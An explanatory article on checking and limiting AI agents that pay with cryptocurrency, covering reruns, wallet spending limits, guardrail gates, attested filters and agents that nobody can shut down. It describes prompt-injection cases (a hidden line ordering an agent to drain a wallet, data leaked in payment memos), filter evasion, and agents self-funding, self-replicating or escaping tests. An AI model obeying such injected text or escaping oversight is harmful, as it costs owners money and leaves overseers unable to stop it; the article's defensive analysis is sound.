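In EigenAI, a committee settles a dispute by rerunning the whole request rather than narrowing the dispute down to one step. The system selects members at random, with better odds for those with larger deposits, and each member compares its output with the operator's byte by byte. If at least two-thirds confirm the operator's output, it stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, and the committee's majority answer replaces the disputed one.

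Alves and colleagues write that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud. It is not enough to ensure that the fraud is punished, because dishonest members with two-thirds of the votes could approve a false result. Under the published rule, a group with just over a third of the votes could also make an honest operator lose its deposit. The design assumes that holders of at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest.

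Privacy in EigenAI also depends on enclaves. The operator publishes an encrypted log of each request, and the decryption key is split among several computers, which release their parts only to committee machines with a valid attestation. An attacker who could forge an attestation might collect enough parts to read the shop's file. Alves and colleagues say the operator cannot read customers' data, but in their procedure the operator encrypts each request only after running it. Unless the operator also uses an enclave, it seems able to read the file before encrypting it.

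EigenAI doesn't yet fully cover agents that use outside tools. If the analysis agent looks up a supplier's website and the page changes the next day, a rerun may give a different report even though nobody cheated. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of such lookups.

### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

TOPLOC, published in 2025, does not need an exact match. As the model generates text, the operator records a compressed selection of its largest internal values. A checker later runs the model over the finished text and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. A different model usually produces clearly different values. Checking is faster than generating the text because the checker can process it all at once instead of word by word.

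An operator might try to get around this by having a small model write the report, then running the advertised model over the text once to get genuine values. Song calls this "laundering". To catch it, a checker must also test whether the advertised model would have produced that text.

Whoever runs these checks needs the model's weights, the complete prompt and the random seed. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and the operator can share the prompt and seed. With a closed model, customers can't get the weights and may not see instructions that the provider adds to their prompts. The provider could give a few auditors everything needed for the checks, but customers would have to trust the auditors, and the provider would have to trust the auditors not to leak the weights.

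### Who pays for the checking

Optimistic verification has an incentive problem. If operators never cheat, checkers never earn a reward, so they stop checking, and operators can then cheat without being caught.

Suppose a rerun costs one cent and a successful challenger receives $20 from the operator's deposit. Checking is then profitable only if more than one report in 2,000 is false. If operators cheat less often, checkers lose money and leave, so rewards alone can't reduce cheating to zero. A larger reward lowers the rate of cheating at which checkers break even, but it requires a larger deposit.

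The usual remedy is to pay for some checks regardless of what they find. In EigenAI, a customer or outside observer can ask a few randomly chosen checkers to rerun a result, and part of the system's usage fees could fund this. An operator can't lose its deposit from one of these light audits alone, so a mismatch still has to go to a full committee. Other systems randomly assign checkers who can lose their own deposits. Customers ultimately pay for these checks through higher prices.

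Paid checkers may also be lazy. If nearly every report is correct, someone who always answers "correct" will seldom be wrong. The system's managers can catch lazy checkers by secretly planting false results and penalising anyone who approves them. Checkers can also copy each other's answers, much as Bittensor's validators copied scores. To prevent this, the system can require every checker to commit to an answer before anyone reveals theirs.

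An operator that expects to be caught could also abuse the reward for challengers by having an accomplice file the first challenge and recover part of the deposit. EigenAI's rules allow part of the deposit to be destroyed or sent to a common fund, which makes this abuse more expensive but leaves less to reward honest challengers.

### How the three methods compare

| | Zero-knowledge proofs | Secure enclaves | Repeated computation |
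|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | Roughly 40 to 90 times the cost of running the model | Less than 7% for most requests | About 2% in EigenAI, plus at least one full run for each check |
| Delay | Often minutes | Almost none | The result arrives at once but is final only after the challenge window |
| Whom to trust | Nobody who runs the model, but the proof software must be correct | The chip maker, the firmware's authors and whoever has physical access to the server | At least one honest checker, and whoever decides disputes |
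| Works for closed models | Yes, if the proof hides the weights | Yes, on supported chips | Only if the provider gives checkers the weights |
| Hides the file from the operator | No | Yes, if the enclave holds | No |

An enclave can keep a closed model's weights secret from the host and attest to their hash. As with a proof, the customer then needs a reference hash from the developer or an independent evaluator. But Song notes that attestation for confidential GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run large models.

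For the shop's four-dollar report, the choice depends largely on where the server is and whether the model is open. If the operator rents an enclave from a well-known cloud company, an attestation costs little and gives fairly good evidence. The evidence is much weaker if the server is in the operator's garage. If the model is open, the shop could pay a second company to rerun the request. Solberg's figures imply that running a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens costs about a seventh of a cent, compared with 6.4 cents for proving it. The second company would need a compatible setup or a method that tolerates rounding differences, and the shop would have to let it see the data too.

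## Guardrails: limits set by the wallet and proof that a safety filter ran

The shop can use proofs, enclaves and reruns to check which model wrote a report, but they don't protect it from its own purchasing agent's mistakes. The report might contain a hidden line telling the agent to send the shop's whole balance to a new address. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and all its other input as text, and can mistake one for the other. Guardrails are rules or filters that block some of an agent's actions or outputs. Some limit payments from inside the wallet, where hostile text has no effect on them.

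### Limits in a contract wallet

Under *ERC-4337*, an Ethereum standard for contract wallets, each wallet runs its own validation function before a requested transaction. Developers can program a wallet to check the amount, recipient and time as well as the signature.

The shop owner can therefore keep the wallet's main key at home and give the purchasing agent a second, temporary key with fewer powers, often called a session key. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes a similar arrangement, in which the owner signs a permission once and a smart contract enforces it. With the fields that Base lists in its guide for AI agents, the shop's permission might look like this:

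| Field | The shop's setting |
|---|---|
| Account | The shop's contract wallet |
| Spender | The purchasing agent's address |
| Token | USDC |
| Allowance | $10 per period |
| Period | 86,400 seconds (one day) |
| Start | Monday, 9 a.m. |
| End | Friday, 5 p.m. |

The contract keeps a running total and resets it at the start of each period. If the agent has spent $8 since 9 a.m. and tries to pay another $4, the payment fails. The five $10 limits add up to $50, the same as the limit in the shop's earlier credential, but here every payment counts towards one total, whichever seller receives it. The reset leaves a small gap, since a thief with the agent's key could take $10 just before 9 a.m. and another $10 just after.

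These fields don't restrict whom the agent pays. The owner could add a list of allowed recipients, but a list of known sellers would also stop the agent from hiring the analysis agent for the first time. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires the owner to approve, on their own device, any payment that fails any of eight fixed checks. The checks cover the size of the payment, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether this is a first payment to the recipient, the minimum balance and the overall budget. Raising a limit requires a fingerprint or similar confirmation. An owner who has to approve every four-dollar payment to a new seller may soon do so without looking.

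Limits in the wallet hold even when the model has been fooled. If the hidden line gets the purchasing agent to sign a transfer of $4,000, the contract rejects it because it exceeds the $10 daily allowance. The contract doesn't take the report as input, so no wording in it can change the result. The agent can't raise its own limit, because that requires the owner's key. The attacker can still take up to $10 a day until the owner notices. This protection assumes that the contract has no exploitable bug and that the agent has no other way to move the money.

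Gong recommends placing exact limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving questions that require interpretation to software and people outside it. For example, a contract can check whether a seller is on a list, but not whether the seller suits the job.

ERC-8004 does not set these limits. Ethereum's second draft of the standard contains no spending limits and calls payments "orthogonal" to the protocol, although Mao and colleagues list spending limits among its features. An agent with a complete registration may therefore have a wallet with no spending limit.

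### Conditions that travel with the transaction

A spending cap works well for a four-dollar payment but less well for a currency exchange, where a large sum leaves the agent's wallet and what matters is whether enough comes back.

Suppose the shop's wallet holds ether and the purchasing agent wants to swap some for USDC to pay suppliers. It uses an exchange that runs as a smart contract, with a pool of each currency and a price that moves with every trade. Many wallets simulate such a transaction first and show the expected result, but the transaction executes later, when the price or the exchange's program may have changed. According to Algithami's survey of agents on blockchains, anyone can see pending transactions and profit by placing their own around them. In a "sandwich" attack, a trader who sees the shop's pending swap buys USDC first, which raises its price, lets the shop's swap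 go through at the worse price, and then sells the USDC.

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this change between the check and the execution state drift, and proposes a guard that accounts for it. The guard is a separate program that holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The guard runs the proposed transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and records what enters and leaves the wallet.
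2. It checks the result against the owner's policy, for every price within 0.5% of a reference price.
3. It works out conditions for the real transaction, such as a minimum amount to receive, and proves that any result meeting them also meets the policy.
4. It signs the transaction with these conditions attached. The wallet executes the transaction, measures the result and cancels everything if any condition fails.

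The wallet does all of step 4 within a single blockchain transaction, so nobody can change anything between the swap and the measurement.

#### One swap in numbers

Ghosh's policy limits the unexplained loss L, which is the value that left the wallet minus the value that came in and any approved payments to listed recipients. If V is the value that left, again without approved payments, the rule is

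L ≤ 0.03V + $25

The losses in one session must also stay below $5,000 in total. The 3% leaves room for ordinary trading costs.

Suppose the agent wants to swap 2 ether, worth $3,000 each, and the simulation returns 5,980 USDC. The guard assumes the least favourable prices in its range:

- The ether could be worth 0.5% more, so the wallet may be giving up 2 × $3,015 = $6,030.
- Each USDC could be worth 0.5% less, so the wallet may be receiving 5,980 × $0.995 = $5,950.10.
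- The loss is then $79.90, and the policy allows 3% of $6,030 plus $25, or $205.90.

The swap passes. The guard allows the real result to fall 1% short of the simulation, so the minimum is 5,920.20 USDC. At the least favourable prices, receiving that amount would mean a loss of about $139.40, which is still within the policy. The guard signs on condition that at most 2 ether leave the wallet, at least 5,920.20 USDC arrive, and the wallet's balance of any other currency the guard tracks does not decrease.

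If a sandwich attack would cut the result to 5,800 USDC, the wallet cancels the swap. The shop keeps its ether and loses only the transaction fee. But the conditions are public too, so an attacker could aim for a result just above the minimum and take up to about $60.

The extra checks used a median of 41,100 gas, which costs about 12 cents at the gas price used earlier for a simple transfer and almost $2.50 at twenty times that price. This cost matters little for a $6,000 swap, but it could exceed half the price of a $4 report.

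#### The test with 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard in a simulated market on ten versions each of 14 attacks and 12 legitimate activities. An attack counted as harmful if, without any defence, money reached the attacker or was destroyed, or if the attacker took over a contract the wallet owned.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Legitimate scenarios passed (of 120) | Attackers' total gain |
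|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of allowed contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, without conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% (131) | 97.5% (117) | $42,000 |

The difference comes largely from 50 scenarios in which something changed after the check. Simulation alone missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40, because the attackers exploited contracts that were on the list. With Proof-Gated Signing, the wallet cancelled 40 of the 50 transactions. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions but found no profitable way to trade within them.

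One of these attacks would not show up in the shop's balance. The agent pays a supplier in a token whose creator can charge a fee on transfers. The fee is zero when the guard runs its simulation, then the creator raises it to between 30% and 90%. The shop would send the right amount, but the supplier would receive only what remained after the fee. Proof-Gated Signing stopped all ten versions of this attack because its conditions also cover what the supplier receives. When Ghosh removed this check, all ten succeeded.

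Ghosh also asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review the transactions in a subset of 120 scenarios. The model stopped 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing, and did no better overall when it could see the simulation. In one attack, the exchange's owner replaces the exchange's program after the check. The model approved two of five versions of this attack from the description alone, and all five after seeing a simulation that showed no harm.

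In a smaller test, two models operated the wallet themselves while reading material that contained hostile instructions. They ignored many of the instructions, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge between blockchains. The guard blocked the deposits because they would have sent money out of the wallet and returned nothing. It would block a deposit into a genuine bridge for the same reason unless the owner had approved the bridge in advance.

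#### The slow drain

All nine failures were versions of one attack. A dishonest exchange takes about 1.8% of each swap, below the 3% limit per transaction, and gets the agent to repeat the swap 20 to 30 times. The session budget eventually stops the losses, but by then the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with between $5,700 and $10,800 without any defence. Each new session has a new budget, so an attacker can wait and repeat the attack.

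A lower budget would reduce the damage, but ordinary trading costs also count towards the budget. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, and in three of them the budget blocked transactions after 23 to 31 had gone through.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, and cautions that the 93.6% isn't an estimate of how well the guard would work against real attackers. The exchanges were simplified and the attacks followed scripts. Ghosh also hasn't measured how often real transactions change between simulation and execution. If the kind of transaction an agent makes rarely changes in this way, an allowlist and a spending cap may be enough.

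### How much of this needs a blockchain

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a guardrail that blocks bad payments without a ledger. The guardrail is software that sits between an agent and all of its tools. Before the agent starts work, a language model translates a written policy into simple rules, and ordinary software checks the rules for mistakes. While the agent works, the guardrail checks every tool call against the rules in microseconds, without using a model.

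The gate uses facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a hostile document contains a claim that the user has approved a transfer, and the agent repeats it, the gate ignores the claim. One banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history.

The team tested the gate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. In the banking part, the attacks succeeded in 46.5% of 288 cases without the gate and in none with it. With the gate in place, the agent still tried to make the attacker's call in 122 cases, and the gate blocked it each time.

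The zero leaves out some bad payments. In eight of the 288 cases, the agent followed the hostile instruction but paid someone already in the account's history, which the rule permits. With a different model, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 cases, totaling $41,250. A wallet's list of allowed recipients would also have let these payments through.

The gate can also make an agent much less useful:

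| AgentDojo setting | Legitimate tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In the messaging tasks, users ask the agent to do things like summarise an article that a colleague posted. The agent has to open a link that the user never named, and the gate can't distinguish this from an attack. The shop would have the same problem whenever its purchasing agent found a new seller online.

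Mistakes can also arise when the rules are written. The language model turned an instruction to identify customers before doing anything else into a rule that also blocked the two tools for identifying them, so no conversation could have continued. The automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. If an owner put a faulty rule in a smart contract that nobody could change, the mistake would be permanent. Yu and colleagues have published the final rules but not the gate's program, so outsiders can't rerun the whole test.

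NOMOS shows that a gate can protect against a misled model without a blockchain, as long as the agent can reach the payment tool only through that gate. A bank could give similar protection with a card with a ten-dollar daily limit, and might also be able to reverse a fraudulent payment.

The ledger helps mainly by enforcing the limit where the money moves. Someone who broke into the shop's server could switch off a gate like NOMOS, but would still face the $10 limit in the wallet, provided the owner's key was stored elsewhere. A customer or seller can also read the limit in a public contract instead of relying on the shop's description. The wallet limit protects less if the guard itself holds a powerful key. In Ghosh's test system, an intruder who took the guard's key could call the wallet without any conditions. Ghosh suggests changing the wallet's validation function to accept only transactions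 with conditions attached.

Proof-Gated Signing also needs a ledger to check a result during execution. But much of the drift it protects against comes from trading on public blockchains, where strangers can see a pending transaction and change the conditions under which it executes. The shop has little exposure to this when it sends a seller four dollars in USDC.

### What a wallet cannot block

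A wallet can block only transactions that pass through it. It can't stop the purchasing agent from emailing the shop's 40,000 delivery records to a competitor or giving a supplier false information about an order. Payments can also leak data. One attack in the *NOMOS* tests hid stolen data in the memo field of a $0 transfer. A spending cap would allow that transfer, and only a restriction on recipients could stop it.

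A gate that covers all of an agent's tools can also refuse an email or a file deletion. On an airline customer-service benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that the gate cut the share of bookings, cancellations and other changes that broke company policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. But it checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to its user. In some travel tests, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel, so there was no tool call to refuse. In another case, the policy allowed messages to an address the user had named, so the agent was able to email the user's passport and card numbers there.

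*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter method for actions outside a blockchain. Two parties write their agreement as precise clauses, and the agent works inside a sealed environment called an Airlock. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects every clause. The Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if it is correct. Both parties can verify the Airlock's software by attestation.

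In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The clauses limit spending to €2,000, require hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allow the agent to send the passport only to a particular consulate. The agent books one night for €900, so the proof for any later booking must show that the booking fits within the remaining €1,100. An attacker then emails the agent, asking it to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to send it, but no valid proof exists because the address isn't approved. The agent also never sees the passport's contents, so it can't copy them into an ordinary message.

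The analysis agent would have to read the delivery file to do its job, so hiding the contents wouldn't work for the shop. Instead, the two sides could run the agent in an Airlock whose only outgoing tool delivers the report to the shop.

The proof is only as good as the clauses and the tool descriptions. If a booking tool's description omits a cancellation fee, a correct proof could still permit spending above €2,000. Some clauses also depend on judgement. In the example, a fixed language model rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and both parties agree to treat its rating as true. If the model gives a bad hotel an 8, the Airlock will accept the booking.

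### Proving that a safety filter ran

The shop controls its own agent's guardrails but has to trust other operators' claims about theirs. The analysis agent's operator might advertise a filter that checks every report for false or harmful content, then switch it off to save money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to detect this.

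The operator first loads an open-source program that contains the filter, then adds its own agent, which stays private. All messages to and from the agent pass through the open-source program. Each reply can carry an attestation that covers the open-source program, the request and the reply. The customer checks this attestation against the public code.

The team, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, tested this in March with agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. One filter looked for harmful content and the other checked facts with web searches. The enclave ran on Amazon's cloud, and made both the filters and the agents slower:

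| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for harmful content | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38.0% |
| Checking facts | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply in that test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 24.8% |

Signing added about a tenth of a second, and a customer could check the signature in five milliseconds. The researchers changed the filter's code, the signed statement and the reply in 210 trials, and the customer's check detected every change.

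The server with the enclave cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent. Most of the difference comes from the memory the enclave needs to hold the whole program and its operating system. A busy analysis agent selling four-dollar reports could easily cover this, but one with a single customer a day would lose money because the server costs $4.61 a day.

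#### A filter can run and still fail

The harmful-content filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe messages. F1 combines two measures. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags, here 54%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, here 59%. The score is

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

In a batch large enough to include 100 unsafe messages, the filter would flag 54 of them and miss 46. It would also flag about 38 harmless messages. Each of the 46 missed messages could carry a valid signature showing that the filter had checked it.

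The fact checker did better. It caught 81% of false statements, with an F1 score of 0.76 for detecting them, but it also wrongly rejected 39% of true ones. It might not help the shop much, because a web search can't show whether the report misinterprets the shop's own delivery dates.

Because the filter is public, a dishonest operator can run a private copy and reword a harmful reply until it passes, instead of relying on chance. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets misleading advice past the filter and then shows readers the signature to reassure them. They warn that the method "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

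The signature also covers only part of the process. In the test, the filter's open-source program ran in the enclave, but Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers. The enclave could show that the program had sent the reply to that company for checking, but the customer still had to trust the company to run the right model. The agent's own program could also contain commands that tamper with the filter from inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators add only text instructions. The method doesn't hide the customer's messages from the operator, who could still copy the shop's delivery file.

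These problems hardly arise with a spending cap because the rule is exact. If the contract compared the payment with $10 and rejected anything larger, the cap worked. A content filter's result is a guess about meaning, and proof that the filter ran doesn't show that the result was right. The shop therefore needs both the signature and a record of how often this version of the filter makes mistakes on similar material. Jin and colleagues expect researchers and users to agree on which open-source filters are good enough, since few customers could judge that from the code.

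### Asking a network of auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors judge an agent's sensitive actions before they happen. The auditors can be ordinary programs, language models or people. Sensitive actions include money transfers, file deletions, emails to outsiders and running new code, so the auditors cover many actions that a wallet can't limit.

Before doing one of these things, the agent sends the network a request with its reasons. The auditors consider whether the action fits the user's goal, whether its details are reasonable and whether it breaks a policy. If a majority approves, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent has to make a new plan. A blockchain records the decision, and a deposit system is meant to make careless or dishonest voting unprofitable.

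On tasks from two agent benchmarks, the share of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 67.3% to 71.8%. The system added 340 milliseconds on average and raised costs by 8.3%. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the auditors, because the system also finds and repairs failed steps.

The delay is also too short for every action to have been reviewed carefully. Huang and colleagues allow up to two seconds for an audit by ordinary programs, 30 seconds if language models take part, and 24 hours if humans do. Most actions in the test may have been routine and needed no approval. Checking whether an email leaks the delivery file would take at least a language model, and the auditors would then see the file too.

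The paper's example smart contract for approving actions requires at least two approvers for anything sensitive. As published, the contract only counts the addresses listed in the request and doesn't check whether their owners have agreed, so an agent could get approval by listing any two addresses. The agent also supplies the cost estimate that the contract compares with the spending limit, so it could get an expensive action approved by entering a low figure.

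## Agents that nobody can shut down

The limits in a wallet work because somebody holds a key with more authority than the agent's. The shop owner can cut the purchasing agent's allowance, replace its key or switch off its server. But a developer could use the same wallets, payment protocols and enclaves to build an agent that nobody has that power over.

### An agent without an owner's key

The analysis agent's operator normally holds its keys, pays for its server and can change its instructions. If the agent starts selling false reports, the operator can take its money or shut down the server, and a court can order the operator to do so.

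Suppose an agent's program generates its private key inside a secure enclave and never reveals it. Customers pay into a wallet that only the program controls, and the program pays for its own computing. The operator can no longer take the money or sign messages as the agent. If the program can also move to a new hosting company when the old one closes its account, no single company can shut it down. The program can keep itself running without any desire to survive if it pays its hosting bill before anything else.

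Each of these changes achieves little alone. An agent with its own wallet still stops if its operator unplugs the computer it runs on. An enclave doesn't prevent whoever runs the machine from switching it off.

Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent on a blockchain can't die. It freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later. The owner's death changes nothing on the blockchain, because the keys remain valid. But the agent's model has to run off-chain, so somebody must still be willing to host it.

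### New routes to harm

Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that four properties of blockchains make agents more dangerous than access to ordinary money would. In their example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

Sovereignty means that no central authority controls the blockchain. A bank could close an ordinary pyramid scheme's account, but no bank holds the money in a scheme run by a smart contract. Immutability means that nobody can erase the contract, so it could keep attracting victims after someone had shut down the agent. Because of pseudonymity, investigators might never find out which agent launched the scheme, and the agent could launch another. Smart contracts also allow trustless transactions, in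 which neither side has to rely on the other's promise. The agent could use its profits to offer an automatic bounty for a crime, and the criminal would not need to know that an AI system was paying.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the four properties have exceptions, as Marino and Juels acknowledge. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can check and block customers. The issuers of major stablecoins can freeze tokens. Public transaction records sometimes help investigators identify people, and some contracts include an "escape hatch" that lets someone intervene. In 2016, Ethereum's users even rolled back the ledger to stop a single contract, The DAO, but doing so required a disputed change to the entire network.

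An agent could avoid some of these controls, for instance by using exchanges that check customers poorly. The authors therefore want developers to test agents and set up spending limits, monitoring and kill switches before giving them access to cryptocurrency, because a limit added after an agent has moved its money won't help.

### From tool to self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human participation. They describe four levels of independence:

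| Level | What the agent can do | How people could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | End the program or revoke its accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the server or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and set up copies of itself | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
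| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its methods and code when platforms or markets change | No single party could easily do so |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers its costs. Suppose the analysis agent sells 20 reports a day at $4 each and spends $75 a day on models, servers, fees and failed attempts. It earns $80 a day, so it can continue indefinitely. If competition cuts the price to $3.50, it earns $70 and draws $5 a day from its savings.

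At the third level, an agent's survival depends on how fast it copies itself and how fast hosting companies remove the copies. If an agent with ten copies makes three more each week, the last copy disappears after ten weeks if the companies remove four a week, but the number keeps growing if they remove only two.

Each copy could keep its own money or share a wallet with the developer. If the wallet is shared, the developer can stop the copies by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because they give developers a reason to build such agents. Someone may therefore still profit from early self-sovereign agents, and investigators could look for that person.

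Allen and colleagues describe two ways an unstoppable agent could arise. Somebody could deploy one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its test environment and copy itself. In tests they cite, models copied themselves on the same machine. The models also completed many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves to outside infrastructure, but not the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle.

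These tests used older models, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The same is true of a 2025 benchmark that Qu and colleagues cite, in which leading agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. According to Allen and colleagues, the length of task that leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Identity checks may remain an obstacle for longer, because companies can make them stricter.

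An agent at the fourth level wouldn't necessarily do harm. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. An agent with no owner might sell honest reports for years, but if a model update made it misread every date, nobody would have the authority to correct it.

### Why people build them

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on ten public talks and interviews with 13 people with experience of decentralised agents, mostly developers and company founders. The main motive reported was distrust of human operators. People who put money into a cryptocurrency project often fear that its manager will sell everything and disappear. If the agent alone holds the key, the manager can't do that. Others liked that an agent would keep carrying out a group's policy after the volunteers who wrote it had left.

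*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-replicating program that ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. Its creators wanted to make artificial agents that live for themselves rather than serve as tools for people.

Removing the manager replaces the risk of theft with the risk that the model makes a mistake or that somebody tricks it. A kill switch would reduce the second risk, but investors would then have to trust whoever held the switch. Hu and colleagues regard this as the central dilemma of such agents.

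Many of these agents are less independent than the ideal. One interviewee pointed out that the models and the software connecting them usually run outside the blockchain. Another said that most agents would fail if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. A developer whose team kept an agent running believed the team was legally responsible for whatever the agent did, even though someone else had launched its token.

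An agent's creator may want to restore human oversight. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous in 2024 for promoting a cryptocurrency token, came to control tokens worth millions of dollars. Its creator then considered placing them in a charitable trust, with a board of trustees to guide the chatbot's development.

### What happened at Spore.fun

The best-documented experiment is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, a company that rents out enclaves. Each agent issued its own token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it failed to do so within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

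Phala advertises that the agents evolve without human intervention. Hu and Rong (2025) studied them in *Spore in the Wild* by reading 17,214 posts, tracing transactions and interviewing two of the core developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, but the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The experiment showed that an agent with sealed keys could cover its costs for almost five months. But its income came from people speculating on its token, and could have ended if their interest fell. The experiment did not test whether an agent could support itself by selling a service, such as analysis for a bicycle shop.

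People also intervened repeatedly. Automated traders bought up new tokens before ordinary buyers could, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to keep the agents viable. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that token holders voted on the traits of the agents' offspring. Internet trolls repeated an insult until an agent stored it in its memory and began using it. X limited how often the agents could post and could have suspended their accounts, and Phala supplied the machines.

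Sources disagree about whether Spore.fun's developers could stop its agents. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that even the original deployers could not end the agents' execution, but their earlier case study describes a kill switch that let the developers stop any agent at will. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* also described adding a kill switch that made the server stop an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. The earlier accounts are more convincing because they draw on interviews with people who built the system. Spore.fun therefore came close to the second of Qu and colleagues' levels, but it did not produce an agent that nobody could shut down.

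### Rules that need somebody to obey them

Most AI rules tell a person or company what to do. A regulator identifies the developer or the company using the system, sets a requirement, checks compliance and penalises violations. Hu and Rong argue that decentralised AI can break this process in two ways. An accountability gap occurs when nobody can identify a responsible party, for instance because an anonymous developer released the analysis agent and disappeared. An incapacitation gap occurs when the authorities know who the developer is, but the developer can't change or stop the agent.

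The paper's example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, yet the contracts kept working. American sanctions nevertheless sharply reduced the amount of money passing through them, because other companies stopped dealing with the service.

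Authorities may find it easier to put pressure on an AI agent than on Tornado Cash. The mixer's contracts need no server of their own, and users pay a fee for each call. The analysis agent needs a model, a machine and enough customers to pay for both, so authorities could act against whoever supplies the model or the machine.

Existing financial rules don't make clear who is responsible for an agent. Allen and colleagues explain that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, treats businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who simply use it. The case against mixers like Tornado Cash rested on maintaining a service, not just writing the original code. If an agent sets up and maintains a service on its own, it's unclear whom the law should treat as the operator.

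Hu and Rong propose building technical limits into the networks that agents use, because such limits work whether or not an agent has an owner. A network could, for example, cap the resources that any agent may use. Somebody still has to set the cap and decide when to change it. They accept that this power needs democratic authorisation, openness and a way for people to challenge decisions. Their proposal shifts legal attention from the agent's owner to the people who build the network, and it works only if those people can be found and can change the network.

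### Who could still stop an agent

#### Owner keys and pause functions

The most direct remedy is a key that can pause the agent. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described enclave software that can give this control to one person, several people acting together, or a vote of token holders. If one person holds the key, the agent has an ordinary owner, even if its payments and records are on a blockchain. If any three of five key holders can pause the agent, they share control, but a court could order such a small group to act, or a criminal could bribe them. A token vote spreads control more widely, but a few large holders may decide the result, and the agent can keep spending until the vote ends.

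A contract could let the key holders pause an agent by blocking new payments, without letting them withdraw its money. This would address investors' fear that a manager will run off with the funds, and the rest of the system could stay decentralised. The key holders could still misuse the pause, for instance by demanding a ransom to lift it. Allen and colleagues also mention automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. Someone still has to set the threshold and decide when the agent may resume.

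A pause on payments, like a spending cap, leaves the agent free to send emails. To stop the whole program, the developer has to build in a stop command before sealing the program in an enclave. One interviewee added that proving an agent has stopped for good is very hard, because a copy could start somewhere else.

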